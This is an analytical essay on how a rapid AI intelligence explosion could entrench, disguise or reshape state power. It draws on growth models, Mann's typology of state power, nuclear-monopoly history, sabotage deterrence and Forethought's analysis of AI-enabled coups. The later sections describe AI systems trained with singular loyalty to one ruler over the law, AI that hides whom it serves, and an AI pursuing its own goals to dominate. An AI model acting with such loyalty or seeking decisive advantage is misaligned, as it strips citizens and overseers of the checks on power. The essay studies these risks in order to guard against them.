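# Whether a technological singularity would entrench, disguise or reshape state power

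## The question and the terms it uses

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence improves so fast that people can no longer predict events from past experience. It matters to politics because states rely on arrangements that assume a certain pace. Elections happen every few years, courts take months, and ministries and armies can act only when many people cooperate. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote a paper on the subject with a group that includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that the existing checks on power hold only while no actor can vastly outthink and outperform the others. A sudden advance in artificial intelligence (AI) could give one actor that advantage.

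The worry consists of three claims. A sudden advance could conceal who controls a state. AI development could merge with the security state, meaning a state's military, intelligence and policing bodies, along with the secrecy rules and contractors that serve them. And the new capabilities could empower radical movements that want to overthrow governments or escape them. Concealment and merger mostly help people who already hold power. Well-armed radicals threaten those people, but also give them a reason to ask for emergency powers.

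### Singularity, intelligence explosion and superintelligence

The mathematician I. J. Good described the underlying mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell "us" how to keep it under control. He did not say who "us" is, and much of the political question depends on the answer.

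In current usage, an intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, so that years of advances take months or less. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. The first term describes the speed of progress and the second a level of capability, so either could occur without the other. Steady progress might eventually reach superintelligence, and an intelligence explosion might stall before reaching it.

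In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point at which "our models must be discarded". He expected it between 2005 and 2030, but acknowledged that no one could say much about what would follow: "I have only analogies to point to". He also argued that progress would continue even if every government feared the outcome, because every advance in automation brings a military, economic or even artistic advantage, and a government that forbids the technology only ensures that someone else gets it first.

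Vinge's argument rests on incentives. He offered no historical case of a ban failing in this way, and his one example of a prohibition comes from the novel *Dune*. The argument is weaker if rivals can verify that they are all keeping to a shared limit, or if one developer is so far ahead that it can wait without losing its lead. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, still treats legislation, monitoring and speed limits on AI self-improvement as possible.

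Two asides in Vinge's paper come closer to the subject of state power. Vinge remarked that software for helping teams work together would, in a political setting, enforce the power of whoever makes the rules. Vinge also attributed to the engineer Eric Drexler the suggestion that governments with sufficiently advanced technology might decide they no longer need citizens.

The difference between a sudden singularity and fast but steady progress matters more to institutions than to engineers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. But they argue that a real acceleration would be uneven, because people would not think ten times faster and many institutions keep rigid schedules. They therefore also imagine a century in which technology changes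 at its actual speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. For political purposes, a workable test of suddenness is whether an election, a court case or a budget can be completed between one large jump in capability and the next. This test does not require a mathematical singularity, in which a curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that even faster-than-exponential growth need not produce one.

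In late 2026, AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did on its own, under only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March to 26% by August. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated that a year of Anthropic's benchmark gains would have taken two years at the earlier pace, and that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. Chan and colleagues judge that such gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

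Doubling the pace is a large change, but it falls well short of turning years into months. Some researchers doubt that the larger change is possible. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that disruptive discovery depends on empirical investigation, which takes time that no amount of intelligence can remove. If so, states would have longer to respond in fields where progress requires physical experiments, but would gain less time in fields such as software and persuasion, where tests are quick.

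### Two kinds of state power

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguishes two things people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions a state's leaders can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory.

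A Roman emperor had a great deal of despotic power but little infrastructural power, so he had difficulty reaching subjects who stayed out of sight. Modern democracies have strong infrastructural power and weak despotic power. They can tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and they hold a great deal of information about everyone. But their leaders cannot openly expropriate or kill their opponents, and people regard an attempt to do so as a coup. Mann combined these two dimensions of power to define four types of state.

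| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Akkad, Egypt, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Mann found that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, with an enormous boost from industrial society. Despotic power has risen and fallen in every period with no such trend, and non-despotic states existed as early as the fourth millennium BC. So there is good reason to expect a new technique to extend a state's reach, but much less reason to expect any particular effect on its rulers' ability to act without consent.

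The two dimensions still affect each other. Mann conceded that a state with more reach makes more binding rules, and so is more likely to act despotically toward individuals and marginal groups. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* adds that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime, but that it also gives firms and civil groups ways to contest what the state does. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain, where people took part more willingly. Whether AI could remove this trade-off by doing work that now needs willing people is among the most important unknowns in the subject.

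### How a security state can escape elected control

The political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941), in *The Garrison State*, described a world in which "specialists on violence" displace businessmen as the most powerful group in society. Lasswell expected these soldiers to differ from traditional officers, because running an industrial war machine would require them to learn management, public relations and propaganda. Plebiscites would replace elections, brief ceremonial assemblies would replace legislatures, and the rulers would choose their own successors. The rulers would also use war scares to keep the public willing to go without consumer goods. The language of democracy would probably survive, since any dictatorship can claim to speak for the people.

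In Lasswell's garrison state, soldiers are visibly in charge. Michael Glennon's *National Security and Double Government* (2014) describes a less visible kind of rule. It borrows from Walter Bagehot, who argued in 1867 that Britain had two sets of institutions. The "dignified" ones, the monarchy and the House of Lords, impressed the public, while the "efficient" ones, the Commons, the Cabinet and the prime minister, governed. Glennon argues that in US national security, the presidency, Congress and the courts have become the dignified institutions, and several hundred officials at the top of the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies make most of the key decisions. He sees these officials as responding openly to the incentives that law and politics set for them, not as plotting.

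Glennon's main evidence is the continuity of security policy from George W. Bush to Barack Obama. Obama campaigned against many of Bush's policies but kept most of them, apart from torture, and expanded some. Drone strikes in Pakistan, for example, rose to six times the number under Bush. But continuity fits several explanations. A new president may see the same threats and intelligence as the old one and reach the same conclusion, and the increase in drone strikes seems at least as consistent with Obama choosing the policy as with his being powerless to change it. The *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* on the University of Virginia law school's website calls the theory "only partly correct" and points to policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba, where the White House actually led.

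In a 2014 interview, Tufts Now's *shadow government*, Glennon admitted exceptions, including the president's order to kill Osama bin Laden. He also recalled that Congress pushed back against the security agencies in the 1970s, after Vietnam and Watergate, and passed reforms that later eroded. Dickinson's *Protecting the U.S. National Security State from a Rogue President* (2025) addresses the opposite danger, an elected leader from whom the agencies need protection. An AI system inside the security state could strengthen either the agencies or such a leader, so we cannot tell who gains from "merger with the security state" alone.

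### What "entrench", "disguise" and "reshape" mean

To entrench power is to make current rulers or institutions harder to remove or constrain. More infrastructural power is not enough, since a tax office with better software serves whichever party wins the next election. Evidence for entrenchment would be rulers who, because of AI, survive what used to bring rulers down, such as a lost vote, an adverse court ruling or a mutiny. If governments that adopt AI heavily go on losing office and obeying judges about as often as before, that counts against it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly adds that concentration of power does not establish permanent disempowerment until someone explains why the available means of correction fail. How long the power lasts also matters. Lasswell observed that the great powers give their militaries enormous scope in emergencies, but that temporary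 authority lacks the permanence and acceptance of a garrison state.

Disguise concerns what people know about who holds power. Lasswell distinguished authority, meaning who people formally expect to decide, from control, meaning who actually decides. AI disguises power when it widens the gap between the two and hides that gap from outsiders. Logs, leaked instructions or testimony could reveal this by showing that someone else made a decision that everyone attributed to a minister or a neutral machine. The claim would be weaker if auditors could trace decisions to the people who made them, and if replacing those people changed the decisions. Disguise is the hardest of the three claims to test because a successful disguise leaves little evidence. A lack of evidence therefore does little to refute the claim, but it does not support it either.

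Mann's definition of the state gives a test for "reshape". A state has distinct institutions and staff, its authority radiates from a centre, it covers a fixed territory, and it makes binding rules there. AI reshapes state power if it moves some of that work to another body, such as a company, or shifts it between branches of government. A company that could veto a government's use of force would be strong evidence of reshaping. Wealth and influence alone would not be, since General Motors, as Mann put it, ruled the assembly of automobiles and not the territory around Detroit. If companies still obey government orders, and governments can replace a supplier that refuses, the state has kept its form. That form is fairly recent, and Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, calls the rise of states and corporations an earlier singularity.

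All three can happen at once, as they did in Bagehot's Britain. Power moved from the Crown to the Commons and the Cabinet, which reshaped the state, while the ceremonies that the Crown and the Lords kept disguised the move. Bagehot thought open knowledge of the move would have caused a crisis of public confidence, so the disguise helped to entrench the new rulers. Glennon suspects that it fooled fewer people than Bagehot supposed. In an AI version, ministers who sign whatever a classified system recommends would have a ceremonial role, like the Crown, and whoever writes the system's instructions would hold the real power, like the Cabinet.

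### What a precedent can show

Since no singularity has happened, most of the evidence about its politics comes from older technologies, such as writing. In Mann's history of literacy, writing began inside the Mesopotamian state, where scribes at temple storehouses recorded who owned and owed what. For a long time only the bureaucracy could read, and literacy supported the despotism of the Akkadian and later empires. Around the beginning of the first millennium BC, alphabetic script and parchment became common. Traders, village priests and small trading peoples such as the Phoenicians and Greeks took the lead, and literacy began to undermine despotism. Mann thought this typical, and held that virtually no technique of power belongs necessarily to the state. States also adopt techniques developed outside them. The Soviet Union, for example, took over methods of accounting, communication and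 surveillance similar to those that Western capitalist enterprises had pioneered.

The case shows that a state can strengthen despotic rule by monopolising a powerful information technology. This mechanism failed at diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holder to rivals and the public. Observers of AI can therefore watch for diffusion, but the case does not show how long a monopoly on advanced AI would last. Literacy took many centuries to spread beyond the state, after which a trader needed only parchment and a teacher. Advanced AI might leak within months, or it might stay with whoever owns enough computing hardware.

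Precedent cannot supply a probability either, because there has been no singularity and a frequency needs comparable cases to count. Lasswell faced the same difficulty in 1941, when there was no example of a military state with modern technology. He called the garrison state a "developmental construct", meaning an imagined future constrained by careful study of the past, and denied that it was a forecast. He left readers to assign subjective probabilities to it and to its rivals. The United States, one of the countries Lasswell thought might take that path, kept its elections and competing parties through the Second World War and the Cold War. That outcome is a reason to look for what held the process back, but it does not show how often such a process succeeds.

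MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about uneven acceleration limits a deeper objection, that perhaps no precedent applies to a singularity if it is by definition the point where old models fail. Precedents about human beings still apply for as long as human beings hold the relevant positions. Soldiers have refused to fire on a crowd many times, and that history is relevant to any regime that still depends on soldiers, however fast its computers are. Those cases stop being relevant when machines replace the soldiers.

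## How a short lead in AI could become a lasting advantage

A monopoly on a powerful technique usually ends when others learn to copy it, as happened with writing. A lead in AI might last longer, because AI systems can help build their successors. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

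Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another when its AI systems become able to do research as well as its staff. The leader can run many copies of them on its computing hardware. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and that an AI system needs about half a million to do a researcher's daily work. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that is equivalent to roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

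The copies look for ways to make AI software cheaper to run or more capable. Each improvement gives the leader more or better researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. Three months later the rival automates its own research and begins the same process, but by then the leader is improving faster. Ord warns that this widening gap makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a developer can use a better program almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

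### The growth model

Whether the gap really widens depends on a race between two effects. Better software supplies more research labour, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues write software quality as A and the effective amount of research labour as E, and model progress as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, since software that is twice as good supports twice as much research labour. The growth rate of software quality is then

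$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where c is a constant. The ratio λ/β is the "returns to research effort", or r. In steady growth, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research labour.

If r is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last, so a rival three months behind closes the gap in relative terms by following the same curve. If r equals 1, the pace stays constant and a three-month lead gives the same advantage as it does today. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the leader pulls further ahead for as long as r stays above 1. r cannot stay above 1 forever, because progress eventually meets physical limits.

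The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill studied three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent pace of software progress. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. The 17 months start when AI research is fully automated, which has not happened yet.

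These estimates are uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill estimated research labour by counting authors on published papers, and they describe the data and assumptions in this debate as shakier than most people realise. Developers were also buying far more computing hardware in the years the data cover, so some of the apparent improvement in software may come from the extra hardware, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make the true r higher.

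The λ value of 1.40 is also odd, since it means that twice as many researchers produce about 2.6 times as much progress. Ord caps λ at 1, as do Whitfill and Wu, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, progress still accelerates, but the calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17.

### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues list four things that could hold back an intelligence explosion. One is diminishing returns, which researchers try to measure by estimating r. The others are limits on computing hardware and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and processes that simply take time.

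Researchers need computing hardware, or "compute", to test their ideas. Millions of AI researchers could speed progress up enormously if clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments, but they would mostly be waiting for compute if every idea needs a large experiment. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which is closer to the truth, using data on spending and staffing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, a number that is high when labour can replace compute and zero when the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Their baseline model gave 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute quite easily. A second model, which allowed for frontier experiments needing more compute as models get bigger, gave −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would rule out a software-driven explosion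 in AI progress.

The study has only 27 observations, and it assumes that every firm in every year spent a third as much compute on research as on training, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The evidence on compute is divided. Whether compute would be a bottleneck depends largely on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Even a bottleneck could leave room for a great deal of acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows that, under one common assumption about compute, the speed-up could reach at most about 30 times, however many AI researchers a developer adds.

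Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have got around this in mathematics and programming, where models can generate their own attempts and a computer can check them, but results in biology can rarely be checked so quickly.

Tasks that only humans can do set a different limit. If people had to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, the whole could never go more than ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which provide more AI labour from the same hardware, from capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do. Since research needs both AI and human work, a leader that only made its AI more efficient would have more and more AI labour waiting for the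 human tasks to be done. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that extra compute for running AI researchers becomes less valuable when human labour does not keep up with it.

Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation. In one test, an automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be somewhat looser than at the main event. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers frontier AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, the last tasks left to humans will be choosing what to work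 on and judging whether it worked.

A frontier training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the "generation time". If this time cannot shrink, gains cannot arrive more often, but progress can still be very fast because each round may bring a larger gain than the last. Developers could work around long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model or by training more efficiently. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far such methods can go.

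### What a three-month lead would be worth

If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at today's pace. In the growth model, software quality currently doubles every 4.5 months, so a developer three months ahead has software about 1.6 times as good as its rival's. At a steady ten times that pace, the same lead would make its software about 100 times as good.

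The result depends heavily on the frictions. The table shows the same three-month lead under different assumptions. The second row is an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes that three months of each year's work are training runs that cannot be shortened, and that everything else goes ten times faster.

| Assumption | Pace compared with today | Value of a three-month lead, in progress at today's pace |
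|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1 | 3 months |
| Fixed training runs, other work ten times faster | about 3 | about 9 months |
| Full tenfold acceleration | 10 | 2.5 years |
| The 30-fold ceiling that Forethought calculates | 30 | 7.5 years |

The tenfold row assumes that the pace has already been ten times today's for three months. The gap is smaller while the pace is still rising. In the 17-month projection, a rival three months behind would trail by about 16 months of today's progress when the leader reached the tenfold pace. The same equation reaches infinity about two months later, so it must stop being accurate before then.

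A ceiling on the pace of AI progress reduces the lead and can also stop it from growing, because the rival can reach the same pace once the leader can no longer accelerate. If both approach a limit on what software can achieve with the available hardware, a rival three months behind gets there three months later and the lead disappears. The contest would then depend on who owns the most chips, and a developer with twice as much compute could overtake one that started earlier.

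### A lead in capability and a lead in power

Better AI does not automatically give its holder power over other people. In the extreme case, it could give what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological and other superiority great enough to let its holder dominate the world. A holder that used this advantage could create a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The holder might be a company that had overtaken its own government.

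Bostrom compares the typical gap between the leading projects in a technological race with the time AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence. In past races, the gap was usually a few months to a few years. If the transition took days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had begun, but if it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. The 17 months projected by Chan and colleagues fall between these cases, in the range where Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

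The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from July 1945, when it first tested one, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In principle, the United States could have threatened to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union admitted inspectors, abandoned its nuclear research or withdrew its army from Eastern Europe. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, expected the bomb to strengthen his negotiating position when the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. The Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made light of it, and the conference ended without agreement.

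General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project to build the atomic bomb, wrote after the Second World War that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known for his pacifism, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Russell's main proposal, which was somewhat milder, was to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. President Truman adopted none of these proposals. His government's 1950 strategy paper, NSC-68, rejected preventive war, partly because a surprise attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

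The United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, beginning with the mines, and would inspect every country. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls later. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

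Any agreement to share advanced AI would raise the same disagreement over the order of events. The leading country would want verification before it gave anything up, but the country behind would see this as freezing its own programme while the leader kept the weapon and the knowledge.

Four years as the only nuclear power did not give the United States control of the world, largely for practical reasons. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and few aircraft that could deliver them. In 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself bring about surrender. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and American voters wanted their soldiers home. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States responded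 with an airlift. American leaders also did not know how long their monopoly would last. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within weeks.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not become a monopoly on power because the United States had too few bombs, knew too little about its rival and was too reluctant to use the ones it had. AI could relax some of these limits. A developer can copy a program in minutes, whereas each early bomb needed scarce uranium or plutonium. AI may also speed up weapons research and its own improvement, which atomic bombs did not do. Bostrom thought that human leaders hold back partly because they are averse to risk and struggle to coordinate their own side, and that an AI pursuing its own goals might be less constrained.

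But the comparison also exposes a weakness in the worked example. The lead may grow from three months' worth of progress to two and a half years' worth, but rivals are still only three months behind in calendar time. The United States had four years to turn its lead into a usable force. An AI leader would have to design, build and deploy weapons and make its threats credible with rivals only three months behind. It could keep its relative advantage for longer if it kept accelerating, but factories and armies would not accelerate with it. A rival with nuclear weapons could also still retaliate, whatever its position in AI.

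Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI might remove that last obstacle. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals by means such as a devastating cyberweapon but cannot escape nuclear retaliation, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it can do both. Systems that located every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or missile defences that stopped a retaliatory strike, would bring a strategic monopoly closer. A high score on a test of AI research would not show that an AI could deliver either of these. Submarines are hard to find because of the physics of the ocean, and better software would still depend on sensors that someone has built and put in place.

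### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one of them a strategic monopoly, and that the expectation of sabotage will deter such projects. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with espionage, then interfere covertly, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It would next launch overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants and, if necessary, missile strikes. The leading state would struggle to protect its project, because an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build and is still vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

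"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states already deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, but that this deterrence must be maintained. It recommends that states make clear which actions would provoke each step of escalation, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. Without these measures, an unprovoked attack on a data centre that only ran a consumer chatbot could start a needless war.

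In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that states would behave this way. Deterrence works only if each side believes that its rival takes superintelligence seriously, will notice an attempt to build it and will risk war to stop it. Preventive strikes have been rare even when the case for them was strong, and North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that no one would escalate far enough to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Superintelligence is also a vaguer threshold than a nuclear test, and a developer that hid its progress could cross it before anyone had decided to act.

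Mowshowitz also asks what sabotage would achieve, since a developer with backups could resume a training run and may lose only a few months. A delay that short would matter little in a slow race, but in a fast one it could erase the whole lead. If the leader is three months ahead and about to accelerate, a three-month delay lets the rival catch up and prevents a gap worth two and a half years. The value of a short delay also makes deterrence more dangerous, because it rewards whoever strikes early, when the evidence that a project is dangerous is weakest.

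### Diffusion

Even without sabotage, a lead in AI might not last, because society may be slow to put the technology to use. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. For example, even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that adoption is especially slow where mistakes endanger people.

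An army, like a hospital, adopts AI slowly because it has to buy equipment, test it, write new procedures and persuade officers to trust it. If this takes five years and rivals copy the underlying AI in one, the first developer gains much less than its technical lead suggests. This argument is strong for anything that requires many people to change how they work, but weaker for cyberattacks, because a small team can use a new hacking tool without reforming a ministry. Chan and colleagues think a state could use such attacks to turn a modest lead into a decisive one. The delays can also change, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to find out how institutions could shorten them.

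Copying has so far been quick. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best models that companies offer to the public. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several leading open-weight releases since 2024 have trailed by two to six months, with no sign that the gap was widening. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

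Open models may be further behind than they appear. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka also cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

Even if the lag stays the same in months, the balance of power could shift. If progress were ten times faster, a 93-day lag would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Followers also learn from the products that leaders sell, and they would lose that help if a leader kept its best system for its own research. Even a prompt release would spread only part of the advantage. A government can download a model in an afternoon, but running millions of copies requires data centres that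 take years to build.

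## Ruling without the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers

A lead in AI could also change the relationship between rulers and their own people. Rulers depend on soldiers to fight, officials to collect taxes and enforce rules, and workers to produce what the state needs. All of these people can refuse, and they may do so if a ruler asks too much. If AI could do their work, rulers would no longer need their cooperation and would have much less reason to accept limits on their power.

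Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots capable of replacing soldiers and manual workers. Such robots do not exist yet. The paper also warns about AI that hides whom it serves and leaders who keep the best AI for themselves, but entrenchment could happen without either, because AI that openly obeys a ruler would be enough.

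### Singular loyalty

An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or a small group over the law and the institution it works for. A ruler has to win the loyalty of soldiers and officials and can lose it, but a developer could train loyalty into an AI system and then make as many copies as the ruler wanted.

Forethought describes how this might happen in an army. Tension with a rival country is rising and everyone is in a hurry. Military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out some illegal orders, including orders that could enable a coup, even if nobody was planning one when the army bought them.

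In a civilian version, a popular president announces that AI will work throughout the executive branch, and requires it to prioritize presidential directives and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let the plan go ahead. Mass resignation would normally leave a president with nobody to carry out the policy, but in this scenario AI can fill the vacant jobs.

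Both scenarios depend on institutions accepting such systems. Leaders have an obvious interest in pushing for them and can appeal to the authority they already hold. In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that current US law might allow the government to program military robots to just follow the president's orders, although he thinks this would go against the clear intention of the Constitution. Existing military AI follows instructions and relies on human operators to make sure those instructions are legal, so a government could present an obedient robot army as a continuation of normal practice.

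History gives some support to the idea that rivalry would speed up these purchases. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, found that a country adopted a new weapon about three years sooner if a neighbour adopted it within ten years of its introduction. Being at war during those ten years brought adoption forward by about two and a half years.

A ruler might not need to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Davidson suggests that controlling a tenth of the forces could be enough if the other nine-tenths did nothing. Once in power, the ruler could replace even their own supporters, whom an ordinary dictator has to keep satisfied. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, including coups by company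 leaders, at about 10%, but calls the number "very made up".

### How many people have to comply

Automation might help a ruler by reducing the number of people who must obey an order. Suppose a ruler orders the army to close the parliament, and the order succeeds only if all 20 commanders obey. If each obeys with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the order has a 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, chance of succeeding. If automation reduces the number of commanders to three, the chance rises to 0.8³, or about 51%. With 20 commanders, each would have to obey with probability of about 0.97 to give the ruler the same chance.

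This result depends heavily on the assumption that the ruler needs every commander. If any 14 of the 20 were enough, the order would succeed 91% of the time without any automation. Some orders need only one willing person. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line carried it out. Their refusals still mattered because they warned the public, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. If an AI system had carried out the order at once, the public would not have had that warning.

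The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that commanders decide independently. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others will do. Officers want above all to avoid a civil war and to end up on the winning side. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017).

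Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019) quotes an interview in which Singh explains why plotters seize radio and television stations. Each officer has to believe that the coup will succeed and that every other officer believes it too. A public broadcast can create both beliefs because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. If enough officers believe a claim that the whole army supports the coup, the claim becomes true.

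Singh's account changes the example of the 20 commanders. Suppose that the ruler wins if more than half of them obey, and that each commander wants to be on the winning side. They will all obey if they all expect the others to obey, and all refuse if they all expect the others to refuse. The same commanders, with the same private opinions, could produce either outcome depending on which expectation takes hold, so we learn very little by multiplying their individual probabilities.

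The attempted coup in the Soviet Union in 1991 shows how a stronger side can lose. Singh argues that the plotters had far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, called off their attack on the parliament and soon lost control.

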